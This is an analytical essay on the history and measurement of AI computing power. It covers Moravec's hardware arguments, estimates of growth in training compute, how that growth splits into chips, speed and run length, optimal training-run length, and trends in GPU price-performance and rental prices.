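Moravec calculated that taking the computers from 99% of AI sites and giving them to the other 1% would increase those sites' computing power a hundredfold, putting them about seven years ahead. But he expected the political fallout to cut funding by 90%. Hanson pointed out that this would still leave a tenth of the money for a hundredth of the researchers, or ten times as much each, so by Moravec's logic progress should still speed up. Moravec eventually answered with his model of ever fewer researchers.

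He also wrote that "Microsoft or someone else" might decide to give its researchers far more computer power, which would speed up the work somewhat, but not in proportion. He expected commercial competition to find the best trade-off between "faster typewriters and more monkeys". He therefore foresaw that a company might deliberately raise its AI computing budget, but he expected this to add only modestly to a trend set by prices.

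Hanson also doubted that a lack of computing power was holding AI back, and asked whether Moravec's claim about hardware covered the work of collecting knowledge. Moravec did not answer directly, but said that larger AI systems would need much more experimentation and data gathering than anyone had yet attempted.

Wlodzislaw Duch, another commentator, offered a case where spending on speed had failed. Japan's Fifth Generation project had advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would perform, and "not much came out of it". Moravec thought such efforts were too small, because he estimated that the computers fell short of the brain by a factor of a hundred million. He said the same of the 1960s, when governments spent heavily on projects such as automatic translation and still came nowhere near the computing power they needed. He may be right, but that makes the early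 failures poor evidence for either side, because a project that lacked both the hardware and the knowledge would have failed whichever mattered more.

### How far the account rests on Moravec's own chart

Moravec drew up the charts himself, but in the caption to his chart of computing power per $1,000 in *Faster than exponential growth in computing power* (1998), he credits a class at New York University with the data for 1987 to 1994. Kurzweil's curve looks similar, but *Exponential Growth of Computing* lists Moravec's data among its sources, so the two are not independent.

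Published estimates support the account's claim about prices. A 100,000-fold improvement over 30 years means the cost of computing fell by about 32% a year. Nordhaus's *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* cites early studies that found declines of 15% to 30% a year and recent ones that found 25% to 45%.

The 30 years at 1 MIPS are more doubtful. McCallum gives these figures for the kinds of machine that Moravec says AI groups used:

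| Machine | Year | Price | Speed (VAX-11/780 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDP-1 | 1960 | $542,468 | 0.003 |
| PDP-10 (KA10) | 1968 | $500,000 | 0.2 |
| PDP-10 (KI10) | 1972 | $750,000 | 0.6 |
| PDP-10 (KL10) | 1975 | $900,000 | 1.5 |
| VAX-11/780 | 1983 | $184,000 | 1 |
| Sun SPARCstation 1 | 1989 | $8,995 | 10 |

Speed rose almost 500-fold by 1975, while the price less than doubled. Speed then stayed level for about a decade and had risen again by 1989. On these figures, the stagnation lasted 10 to 15 years.

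The size of the early rise depends on how one measures speed. The same table lists the PDP-1's time for one addition as 10 microseconds. That is 100,000 additions a second, or 0.1 MIPS, about thirty times its overall rating. Even if the PDP-1 is rated at that speed, the KL10 would be about 15 times as fast. McCallum also doesn't record who used the machines, and laboratories often ran old ones. The faster model that DEC gave Stanford in the late 1970s, a KL10, had been on sale since 1975.

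In a comment on The Shape of Code's *Relative performance of computers from the 1950s 60s 70s* (2023), one reader recalls from memory that machines got cheaper but not faster in the ten years from the KL10 to workstations with Motorola's 68020 processor, at least for Lisp, the main programming language of AI.

Moravec's "few million dollars" for the 1960s machines is about right if he meant 1990s dollars. A PDP-6 with four large memory units and a disc file comes to $805,000 in Digital Equipment Corporation's *Programmed Data Processor-6 Price List* (1965). US consumer prices rose about fivefold between 1965 and 1998, which makes that about $4 million in 1998 dollars.

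The evidence least favourable to Moravec comes from OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, which found that the total compute used to train well-known learning systems doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012, and that lean periods in AI funding had little effect on this growth. Both accounts may be roughly right, because a slow machine can do more operations by running for longer, and the most prominent results may not have come from typical machines. OpenAI's figures for these years are also only order-of-magnitude estimates.

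A ten-year stagnation would be enough to show that cheaper computing doesn't automatically give AI programs more computing power. By Moravec's evidence, the cost of a given speed fell about sixtyfold between the KL10 of 1975 and the $10,000 Sun-3 of the mid-1980s, but a program ran no faster on the newer machine. Falling prices gave AI programs more computing power only where somebody kept paying for large machines, as in chess, or once researchers stopped moving to cheaper ones. Cheaper computing also didn't increase spending per machine in those years, contrary to what the feedback claim might suggest. Total spending on computers for AI may still have risen, because the number of machines grew so much, but Moravec's charts don't cover it.

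## How much of the growth came from more chips, faster chips and longer runs?

After about 2010, AI developers began training single models on more and more hardware, and training compute grew much faster than it had in the previous fifty years. Published estimates consistently show this faster growth, but their rates range from a little over twofold a year to more than elevenfold, depending on the years and models covered.

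### Total growth since 1952

In 2018 OpenAI estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Compute rose 300,000-fold between AlexNet, the image-recognition model that made deep learning popular, and AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program from Google's DeepMind that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. OpenAI counted operations where a paper gave enough detail, and otherwise estimated compute from the hardware, usually assuming 33% utilisation. It used both methods for AlexNet, and the results differed by about 7%.

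*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covers 123 notable systems going back to 1952. Training compute doubled every 21 months before 2010, roughly in line with Moore's law, and about every six months after that. The paper treats exceptionally large models, beginning with DeepMind's AlphaGo in late 2015, as a separate group. These models used 10 to 100 times as much compute as others of their time, but compute within the group grew more slowly, doubling every 10 months.

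Epoch AI repeated the analysis in 2024 with three times as much data and estimated that training compute had grown 4 to 5 times a year. The late-2026 edition of its summary page, *Trends in AI*, reports growth of 5 times a year since 2020 for frontier language models, defined as the five largest at any time.

| Source | Period | Models | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2012–2017 | Well-known large results | 3.4 months | 11.5× |
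| Sevilla and colleagues | 1952–2010 | All notable models | 21.3 months | 1.5× |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 2010–2022 | Notable models except the largest | 5.7 months | 4.3× |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 2015–2022 | Exceptionally large models | 9.9 months | 2.3× |
| Epoch AI | 2010–2024 | All notable models | 5.9 months | 4.1× |
| Epoch AI | 2018–2024 | Top 10 at release, without two AlphaGo models | 5.8 months | 4.2× |
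| Epoch AI | Since 2020 | Top 5 language models | 5.2 months | 5× |

### Why the rates differ

OpenAI's growth rate is high largely because its series ends with AlphaGo Zero, which used far more compute than almost any other system of its time. In a 2021 analysis cited by Sevilla and colleagues, Alex Lyzhov found that GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, and he concluded that growth had stalled. From AlexNet to GPT-3, compute doubled about every five months.

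Sevilla and colleagues checked whether their larger dataset could explain why their estimate differed from OpenAI's. When they kept only models from September 2012 to December 2017, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's 3.4. So the choice of years matters much more here than the size of the dataset.

In their results, compute doubled every 4.5 months from December 2017 to early 2022, but every 5.7 months over the whole of 2012 to 2022, which is slower than in either part. The overall rate is slower because the second trend line starts about 20 times lower than where the first one ends, and neither line's growth rate includes that drop.

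AlphaGo Zero and the closely related AlphaGo Master also affect the later estimates. Epoch AI regards them as poor examples of modern AI training because they used most of their compute to simulate games, which produced their training data. Including them lowers the estimate of growth at the frontier since 2018 from 4.2 to 3.3 times a year, because both are very high points near the start of the period.

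Researchers have also defined large models differently. Sevilla and colleagues chose their exceptionally large models by eye, then looked for a numerical threshold that gave the same selection. They had only 16 such models and said they weren't confident that these formed a separate category. Epoch AI later switched to a simpler rule, counting a model as frontier if it was in the top 10 by training compute when it came out. Under that rule, the training compute of frontier models grew 5.3 times a year from 2010 to 2024, a period that includes the faster growth before 2018.

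The training compute of language models grew even faster, at 9.5 times a year between June 2017 and May 2024. Much of that growth was catching up, because language models started far below the largest game-playing and image models. After they caught up around 2020, their growth slowed to about 5 times a year.

Epoch AI tested its range of 4 to 5 times a year by projecting from GPT-3's release in May 2020 to GPT-4's in March 2023. Growth of 4 times a year gives 10²⁵ FLOP and 5 times gives 3 × 10²⁵, on either side of its estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. This is a weak test because the data behind the range already included GPT-4. Using only data from before GPT-3's release, Epoch AI found growth of 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 for frontier models. Those rates would have put the largest model of March 2023 between about 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

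The newest figure has a 90% interval of 4 to 6 times a year. Over six years, the low end compounds to about 4,000-fold growth and the high end to about 47,000-fold.

### Estimating compute for closed models

For many of the largest models of 2025 and 2026, outsiders have to estimate training compute with little information from the developer. Epoch AI uses reports about the chips and the length of the run if there are any, and otherwise may estimate compute from the model's test scores. To do this, it takes models whose compute is known, fits a curve relating their compute to their scores on each benchmark (a standard set of test questions), and reads off the compute that corresponds to the undisclosed model's score. Epoch AI used this method to estimate 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model from Anthropic, and marks the figure as low-precision.

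The method assumes that the undisclosed model turns compute into performance about as efficiently as the known ones. Epoch AI therefore limits the comparison to models with similar algorithms when it can. If a developer has found better algorithms that nobody else knows about, the method will overestimate the model's compute.

Benchmark scores can be a misleading guide to how much compute was used to train a model. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You says he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5, which it released in February 2025, was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Estimating compute from coding scores alone would probably have put the two models in the wrong order.

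Errors in the compute estimates for individual models partly cancel in a trend line. They cancel much less if they are all in the same direction, as they might be when the latest estimates depend on similar assumptions about several closed models. If the latest estimates were all ten times too high and those from six years earlier were right, measured growth of 5 times a year would correspond to actual growth of about 3.4 times a year.

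### Chips, speed and days

Epoch AI has also measured three of the four terms in the physical identity separately. It started with models published since 2018 that were in the top 10 by training compute when they came out. It then excluded fine-tuned models, which are existing models given further training, leaving 63. It fitted a steady exponential trend to each term and repeated the calculation on 500 random resamples of the models to see how much the result varied.

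| | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed per chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | 41% |
| Run length | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | 33% |
| Product of the three, models with complete data | 4.27× | 3.58–4.93× | |
| Training compute | 4.17× | 3.74–4.62× | |

More chips and longer runs together account for nearly three quarters of the growth. The shares are calculated from the central growth rates and add up to 101% because of rounding.

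Chip speed doubled about every two years, so faster chips alone would have made training compute grow by a factor of 1.41 a year. That is close to the factor of 1.5 a year that Sevilla and colleagues found for the period before 2010. Growth at the frontier beyond the pre-2010 rate therefore came almost entirely from using more chips and running them for longer.

The 27% is for faster chips, not cheaper ones, and part of it comes from the move to less precise numbers. Epoch AI uses each chip's peak speed in the number format the developer used, or probably used if the format wasn't reported. When the analysis starts in 2017 instead of 2018, chip speed grows 1.6 times a year, which would raise its share from 27% to 33% if the other two trends stayed the same. Some of the extra growth may come from 32-bit training in the early months, because Epoch AI assumes that some older chips switched to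 16-bit numbers only after a software update in June 2017.

### How firm are the shares?

The growth rates in the table don't quite multiply to the total. The product of 1.41, 1.69 and 1.53 is 3.65, while training compute grew by a factor of 4.17 a year. Over six years, the three trends together give about 2,300-fold growth, less than half the 5,300-fold growth implied by the total rate.

Missing data cause the gap. A developer may report the type of chip but not how many it used, so each trend comes from a somewhat different set of models. For models with all three figures, the product grows by a factor of 4.27 a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from the growth in training compute. Epoch AI divides the logarithm of each factor's growth by the sum of the three logarithms, which spreads the missing growth among the factors in proportion. Dividing instead by the logarithm of the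 growth in training compute gives shares of 24% for speed, 37% for the number of chips and 30% for run length, with 9% unexplained.

Nobody knows which factor accounts for the missing growth. If all of it came from longer runs, their share would be about 39%. If all of it came from more chips, their share would be about 46%. The resampling intervals allow a similar range. If the number of chips grew by a factor of 1.50 a year and run length by 1.71, both at the edges of their intervals, longer runs would account for 42% of the growth and more chips for 32%. The order of the two is therefore less certain than it appears in the table.

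Utilisation could explain part of the gap. Epoch AI had figures for only 22 models, and found that utilisation rose by a factor of 1.1 a year, with a 90% interval from 1.0 to 1.2. That would account for about 7% of the growth, but the share could also be zero. Epoch AI left utilisation out because the data were poor and the effect was small.

The results change little when Epoch AI counts the top 5 or top 15 models instead of the top 10. The largest difference is in the top 5, where the number of chips accounts for 48% of the growth. This difference is not statistically significant, though it would be consistent with the largest developers having pulled ahead mainly by building bigger clusters.

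Epoch AI excludes fine-tuned models, so its split mostly describes pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from a large dataset. If developers have since put more of their compute into later stages, the split would not show where that growth came from.

The worked examples in OpenAI's appendix give some idea of the split before 2018. AlexNet used two chips for five or six days. Two Google projects a few years later used far more chips.

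| Project | Number of chips | Speed per chip | Days | Log shares since AlexNet (chips, speed, days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2 | 1.6 × 10¹² FLOP/s | 5.5 | |
| Xception | 60 | 8.5 × 10¹² FLOP/s | 30 | 50%, 25%, 25% |
| Neural Architecture Search | 800 | 4.2 × 10¹² FLOP/s | 28 | 70%, 11%, 19% |

The number of chips is the largest factor in both cases, although the shares differ a lot. Neural Architecture Search trained 12,800 separate small networks to find a good design, and that work is much easier to spread over 800 chips than training one large network. OpenAI noted that ways to use many chips on one problem were still improving quickly at that time.

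### How long should a training run last?

Run length has the clearest limit of the three factors. A developer can keep adding chips as long as it can pay for and power them, but a run that takes several years will finish on old hardware.

*The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple model of when to start training. A developer has a fixed budget and needs a finished model by a deadline T. It buys all its chips at time S and trains until the deadline. If it waits, it gets better chips but has less time to use them.

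Suppose that price-performance improves exponentially at a rate g. With H₀ as its value at the start, the number of operations per dollar is

operations per dollar = H₀ × e^(gS) × (T − S)

To find the best starting time, one takes the rate of change with respect to S and sets it to zero:

H₀ × e^(gS) × [g(T − S) − 1] = 0

The part outside the brackets is never zero, so the best run length is

T − S = 1 ÷ g

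Each extra day of waiting improves the hardware by a fixed percentage, but it also shortens the training run by a day, which is a larger percentage of a shorter run. The developer should wait until the two percentages are equal.

The paper's estimate at the time was that price-performance doubled every 2.46 years, which makes g about 0.281 a year and the best run length 3.55 years, or 42.6 months. By the formula, a two-year run still gets 87% as many operations per dollar as the best one, a one-year run gets 58%, and a three-month run gets only 18%.

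Hardware is not the only thing that improves while a developer waits. If its budget is growing too, a later start also means more chips. If algorithms are improving, a later start means that each operation does more good. All three grow exponentially in the model, so their rates simply add:

best run length = 1 ÷ (hardware rate + budget rate + algorithm rate)

The estimated growth rates in 2022 were 0.28 for hardware, 1.03 for budgets and 0.54 for algorithms. The algorithm rate came from image recognition, where the compute needed for a given result had fallen 44-fold in seven years.

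| What improves during the wait | Chips fixed at the start | New chips added during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 42.6 months | |
| Hardware and budgets | 9.1 months | 42.6 months |
| Hardware and algorithms | 14.6 months | |
| Hardware, budgets and algorithms | 6.5 months | 10.2 months |

Growing budgets therefore have the largest effect, cutting the best length from 42.6 months to about 9. (The essay's introduction still has a limit of under 3 months for the case with all three factors, but its own formula gives 6.5.)

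The last column covers a developer that can add new chips partway through a run. This developer doesn't have to delay the start to use money that will arrive later, because it can spend the money when it comes. When only hardware and budgets are considered, the budget no longer has any effect and the answer returns to 42.6 months.

Better algorithms are harder to include in the calculation, since a developer may have to settle on its training method at the start. Sevilla and colleagues only worked out the case with all three factors and new chips in May 2026, and it has no simple formula. The resulting run length is 10.2 months, shorter than the 14.6 months for hardware and algorithms alone. Budgets still matter because more money means a larger share of the total compute arrives late in the run, when the algorithm chosen at the start is already out of date.

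### Do developers choose run lengths this way?

The model assigns the whole price of the chips to one run, as acquisition cost does, and treats them as worthless afterwards. In reality, the developer can use them for its next AI model or rent them out. If the developer counts only amortised cost, a longer run doesn't provide more operations per dollar, and the reason to start early disappears.

Renting has the same effect. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledged that a developer who rents a small part of a large cloud service should wait until just before the deadline, then train briefly on a huge number of chips. They did not study renting in much depth because they were mostly interested in the largest models. They expected their limits to be too high, because chips break down during long runs and developers don't like to tie up money when the future is uncertain. According to Meta's log for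 its OPT language model, the team could rarely train for more than a day or two before a failure.

A fixed deadline may also seem unrealistic, since many developers would be willing to wait for a better result. The authors replied that competition has much the same effect as a deadline. Laboratories start at different times, and the largest model released in a given quarter will probably come from the laboratory whose run was closest to the best length.

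The model fits developers' behaviour less well. A 2023 comparison with 95 past runs found that they used types of chip that had been on sale for two and a half years on average. If developers were delaying their runs to get better hardware, the chips should have been newer. The trade-off in the model also implies that longer runs would use less cost-effective chips than shorter runs in the same year, but in most years they didn't. One likely reason is that new generations of chips arrive every year or two, so a developer who delays a three-month run by a few weeks usually gets no better hardware.

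The longest of the 95 runs lasted six months, which was below all but the shortest of the limits published by then. This only weakly supports the model, because many other theories would also predict that nobody trains for several years. The model is more useful for setting a rough upper limit on run length than for explaining how developers choose one.

### Are runs still getting longer?

In 2025, Epoch AI revisited run length using 38 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest when it came out. Their run length grew 1.4 times a year, with a 90% interval from 1.3 to 1.5. This is slower than the 1.53 times a year in the three-factor split, which covers all kinds of models and goes back to 2018.

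Epoch AI still describes longer runs as about a third of the growth since 2018. For language models since 2020, the share is probably smaller. If run length grew 1.4 times a year while training compute grew 5 times, longer runs account for 21% of the growth on a log scale. The ends of the two intervals give a range of 15% to 29%. If chips became faster at the same rate as in the wider sample, the number of chips would have had to grow about 2.5 times a year to account for the rest.

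Epoch AI also recalculated the limit. It now put algorithmic progress at 3 times a year and the improvement in price-performance at 1.35 times. In continuous terms, these are rates of 1.10 and 0.30:

1 ÷ (1.10 + 0.30) = 0.715 years = 8.6 months

On the existing trend, frontier runs would reach 8.6 months in May 2027. The 90% interval is wide, from August 2025 to September 2029.

Epoch AI left growing budgets out of this calculation because developers can now add chips during a run. But the case that Sevilla and colleagues added in 2026 shows that growing budgets still shorten the optimal run when algorithms are improving. The equation for that case gives a limit of about 7 months, using the 2025 rates and Cottier and colleagues' estimate that hardware budgets grow 2 to 2.5 times a year. Runs on the same trend would reach that limit in late 2026, about half a year earlier than Epoch AI calculated.

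There is not yet good evidence on whether run lengths kept to the trend in 2025 and 2026. *Trends in AI* still lists longer training as a source of growth but gives no rate for it. For closed models, Epoch AI often has to guess the length of the run to estimate compute, so those models can't provide much of a test.

Grok 4, released in July 2025, provides a rough check on the trend in run length. Epoch AI estimates that training it took about 1,700 times as much compute as training GPT-3, and that xAI's Colossus could have repeated GPT-3's training in under two hours. If xAI used the whole machine throughout, training Grok 4 would have taken up to 140 days, or about four and a half months. The trend implies about the same length for mid-2025. But if the compute estimate is wrong by a factor of 3, the run could have lasted as little as six or seven weeks or as long as 14 months.

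## How much cheaper has a calculation become?

Chips in frontier runs became about 1.4 times as fast each year after 2018, but their prices also rose. Researchers track the cost of a calculation using price-performance, the computing speed that an inflation-adjusted dollar of hardware buys. Their estimates of its growth range from about 30% to nearly 70% a year, mostly because they use different prices, chips and number formats.

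### Price, speed and inflation

Epoch AI estimates that an H100 cost $30,000 in 2023. Its peak speed with 16-bit numbers is 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so a dollar bought 3.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. With 32-bit numbers on the chip's ordinary circuits, a dollar bought 2.2 × 10⁹ FLOP/s, one-fifteenth as much.

The hardware price is often a guess, because large buyers negotiate in private. Epoch AI fills in release prices in its hardware database from news coverage and price archives. Some studies count only the chip, but Epoch AI has also divided the price of an eight-chip server by eight, which includes the cost of connecting the chips.

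Adjusting for inflation makes progress look slightly faster, because a chip that still costs $10,000 after other prices have risen by a tenth has become cheaper in real terms. One recent estimate puts progress at 49% a year in constant dollars and 45% without the adjustment.

*Trends in Machine Learning Hardware*, which Marius Hobbhahn and colleagues wrote for Epoch AI in 2023, was for some time the standard estimate. It covers chips from 2010 to 2023 that were common in machine learning, 33 of which had usable prices. For chips that customers could only rent, it estimates a price from Google's cloud prices, assuming a 40% profit margin. It found that performance per dollar with 32-bit numbers doubled every 2.1 years, or grew 39% a year. The 90% interval is 1.6 to 2.9 years, or 54% to 27% a year.

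Two estimates of yearly progress are easy to confuse because both are about 30%. Rahman (2024), in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year*, gives the growth in performance per dollar, which is equivalent to a 23% yearly fall in the cost of a calculation. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) gives 30% as the yearly fall in cost, which is equivalent to 43% growth in performance per dollar.

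### Shorter numbers and matrix units

A floating-point number consists of significant digits and an exponent that sets its scale. Lemieux and Overton (2026) explain in *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* that the circuitry for multiplying two numbers grows with the square of the number of significant digits. A standard 32-bit number has 24 significant binary digits and a 16-bit one has 11. The squares differ by a factor of 4.8, close to the fivefold difference in chip area that Hobbhahn and colleagues report.

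Shorter numbers also save energy and memory. In one generation of chips, according to Lemieux and Overton, multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes about six times as much energy as multiplying two numbers in Google's 16-bit format. Fetching a 32-bit number from the fast memory beside the chip takes more than a hundred times as much energy as multiplying it. Halving the length of a number halves the energy needed to fetch it and lets the chip fetch twice as many numbers in the same time.

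Training consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices. In 2017 Nvidia also added matrix units, which it calls tensor cores, to its chips. The first version multiplied two four-by-four matrices per clock cycle, doing 64 multiplications and 64 additions. It raised peak speed eightfold, to about 80 times that of the graphics card used for AlexNet.

Neural networks learn from so much data that small rounding errors matter little, so they can be trained with shorter numbers than scientific simulations often need. Developers trained mostly with 32-bit numbers until the 2010s and switched to 16-bit numbers late in that decade. By 2025 they seemed to be moving to 8-bit numbers, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

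Hobbhahn and colleagues compared each chip's speed in shorter number formats with its own 32-bit speed. On average, chips were about 8 times as fast when their matrix units used 16-bit numbers, and about 13 times as fast with 8-bit whole numbers. An eightfold gain is three doublings, which would take about seven years at the rate 32-bit speed was growing. The H100's gains are above average, at about 15 times for 16 bits and 30 times for 8 bits.

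A series that counts only ordinary 32-bit arithmetic leaves out the gains from matrix units and shorter number formats. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) is one example, and according to its notes, modern training is typically faster than its figures. A 16-bit series includes the matrix units but not the move to 8 bits. *To Store or To Regenerate?* fits two trends to the same data, using different number formats. At 16 bits, the cost of a given speed falls by 30% a year. When each chip is rated at the shortest format its matrix units support, the cost falls by 41% a year, which means price-performance grows by 69% a year.

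The choice of number format also affects how much of the growth in compute is attributed to cheaper hardware rather than larger budgets. Training compute counts each operation once, whatever its precision, so price-performance has to be measured in the format developers used for training. If models were trained at lower precision, a 32-bit price series would make the gain from shorter numbers look like growth in spending.

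These gains have a limit. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and Nvidia's 4-bit format of 2025 can represent only 16 values, between −6 and 6. Users compensate for the narrow range by storing an 8-bit scale factor for every 16 numbers, which adds half a bit to each. Another halving would leave four values, and one more would leave two. Each step also saves less than the one before, because multiplications in short formats now use fewer resources than the additions. The switch to matrix units was also a one-time gain, although designers can still build bigger and better ones.

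Forecasts that extend the recent past can therefore go wrong. Huang's law, named after Nvidia's chief executive, is that chip speed doubles every 1.08 years, according to Epoch AI's summary of the literature. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) object that the law mixes number formats from 16 bits down to 4, which they say nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress. They find it implausible that such reductions in bits could continue.

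### Two Nvidia chips, nine years apart

Epoch AI compares Nvidia's P100 of 2016 with its GB300 of 2025. In 2025 dollars, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much and delivers roughly 200 times the performance, or about 37 times the performance per dollar. Performance here means operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. Other measures give very different results for the same two chips. The speeds below come from Epoch AI's list of chips, except for the 4-bit speed, which is Del Sozzo and colleagues' figure for the closely related B300.

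| Way of counting | P100, FLOP/s | GB300, FLOP/s | Growth in speed | Growth per dollar | Growth per dollar, yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, ordinary circuits | 9.3 × 10¹² | 8 × 10¹³ | 9× | 1.6× | 5% |
| 16-bit, fastest circuits | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 130× | 24× | 40% |
| Bits per second | | | about 200× | 37× | 47% |
| Shortest fast format (16-bit, then 4-bit) | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ | 740× | 130× | 68% |

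In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, a dollar spent on the GB300 buys only about 1.6 times as much speed as a dollar spent on the P100, because Nvidia devoted most of the newer chip to low-precision numbers and matrix operations. The last row overstates the gain for training, because few developers have trained large models in 4-bit numbers. The second row is probably closest to the gain developers got, with an additional gain for those who moved to 8-bit numbers.

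Even that row doesn't account for memory. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory capacity per dollar grew only 5.8% a year among the fastest Nvidia chips of each year. Utilisation falls when chips wait for data from memory, so the real gain may be smaller than the gain on paper.

### Chips released and chips bought

Until recently, Epoch AI's main estimate was that price-performance grew about 37% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues' results imply the same rate. For the best Nvidia data-centre chip of each year from 2007 to 2025, they found that 16-bit speed grew 68.7% a year and launch price grew 22.7%, so speed relative to price grew about 37% a year (1.687 / 1.227 ≈ 1.37). They didn't adjust for inflation, and doing so would raise the result to about 40%. The two estimates are not fully independent, because Del Sozzo and colleagues took some of their prices from Epoch AI.

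The late-2026 edition of Epoch AI's summary page has replaced the 37% with 49%, from a series that weights chips by how much buyers spent on them. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, Epoch AI calculates

price-performance = total performance of all chips sold ÷ total amount paid for them

A trend by release date gives every chip model equal weight, however many units were sold. The new series counts a chip from when people start buying it until they stop. The 90% interval for the new trend is 36% to 66% a year, which narrowly includes the old figure.

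The short period explains part of the difference. Price-performance grew only 6% a year from the start of 2023 to mid-2024, when most buyers were choosing H100s. It then roughly doubled in a year as they moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation. Three years that include one such jump are a weak basis for a long-run rate. From the first quarter to the last, the series rose from 5.6 × 10¹¹ to 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar, or 40% a year, well below the fitted line's 49%.

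The way performance is counted explains more. Halving the number of bits in each number usually doubles a chip's speed, so the chip still processes the same number of bits per second. But the B300 runs about three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, so it scores higher on this measure if its 4-bit speed counts. Epoch AI apparently counts it, since the GB300 is only 130 times as fast as the P100 at 16 bits. The GB300 and its predecessor, the GB200, run equally fast at 16 bits, yet the GB300 gets a third more performance per dollar in Epoch AI's data. The GB300 accounted for over half of all spending in the last quarter. If Epoch AI counted it at its 16-bit speed, growth from the first quarter to the last would fall from 40% a year to about 31%.

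Google's and Amazon's own chips raise the level of the series more than its growth. Epoch AI prices them at what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners, which excludes the large profit margin in Nvidia's prices. Google's TPU v6e therefore gets about two and a half times the performance per dollar of a GB300. But Google's chips were already in the series in 2023, and Amazon's, which entered in 2024, never made up as much as 3% of spending in any quarter. For Nvidia's A100, H100 and Blackwell lines alone, growth from the first quarter to the last was faster, at about 46% a year.

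Over a decade or more, the better-supported rate is 37% to 40% a year. The 49% rate is what buyers got during the change from one chip generation to the next.

### Buying and renting

All of these series use purchase prices, but many developers rent their chips. Rent also covers electricity, buildings and the owner's profit, and it depends on how scarce chips are, so it can move differently from purchase prices, as it did in 2026.

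*The Great GPU Shortage* (SemiAnalysis, 2026) reports that the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis, which researches the chip industry and sells price data, surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers each month and checks their answers against actual deals, some of which it arranges itself. It attributes the rise to demand from AI services exceeding supply.

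The price history on SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* page goes back further and runs to April 2026. The last column below uses the midpoint of each price range to calculate the cost of training Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP run. At the assumed 40% utilisation, the run takes about 27 million chip-hours.

| Period | Rent per hour, middle half of the market | Midpoint | Rent for the Llama run |
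|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 | $3.05 | $81 million |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $2.20–2.50 | $2.35 | $63 million |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $1.70 | $45 million |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | $2.35 | $63 million |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | $2.40 | $64 million |

The rent for the same chip fell by about a fifth each year between early 2023 and October 2025, but by March 2026 it had risen back to its level of two years earlier. A 38% rise in the cost of a calculation cancels about a year of progress at 37% a year.

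The rise barely shows in SemiAnalysis's composite index, which combines its survey with prices from cloud companies and online marketplaces. The index was $2.84 in October 2025, $2.80 in March 2026 and $2.82 at the latest reading. SemiAnalysis says posted prices often lag behind the market because sellers set a fixed hourly rate and change it only occasionally. Its table lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February. Most rental business is on contracts of six months or more, so the contract price is the better guide to what a developer would pay for a long training run. But the evidence for a large rise comes mainly from one firm's survey, and April's figure was only slightly higher than March's.

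Newer chips still made calculations cheaper for those who could get them. On the composite index, a B200 from the Blackwell generation rents for $3.68 an hour, 30% more than an H100. The B200 is 2.2 times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic, so a dollar of rent buys about 70% more operations.

A laboratory that bought its H100s in 2023 paid nothing extra for them in 2026, although it gave up more rental income by using them itself. Laboratories buying new machines may have paid more. SemiAnalysis reports that when memory chips became more expensive, server makers raised their prices by significantly more than their own costs had risen. Epoch AI's purchase series ends in 2025, so it doesn't include these increases.

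### Kurzweil's forecast against actual prices

Kurzweil's formula gives 1.1 × 10¹² calculations per second per $1,000 for 2010 and 1.1 × 10¹⁶ for 2023. Before rounding, that is growth of about 9,500-fold over 13 years, or an average of 2.02-fold a year. At the measured rate of 37% a year, price-performance grows about 60-fold in the same period. Kurzweil predicted 13.2 doublings, but the measured rate gives 5.9, a level his curve would have reached by early 2016.

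| | Growth per year | Growth over 13 years |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's formula, 2010–2023 | 102% | 9,500× |
| Kurzweil's formula, moved six years later | 92% | 4,900× |
| *To Store or To Regenerate?*, shortest format | 69% | 950× |
| Epoch AI, weighted by spending | 49% | 180× |
| *To Store or To Regenerate?*, 16-bit | 43% | 100× |
| Hobbhahn and colleagues, 32-bit | 39% | 73× |
| Epoch AI, earlier headline figure | 37% | 60× |

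Only Hobbhahn and colleagues' estimate covers exactly these years. The others show what would have happened if their rates had held throughout. That is a large assumption for the 49% rate, which comes from three years of data. Even the fastest measured rate falls short of the forecast by a factor of ten.

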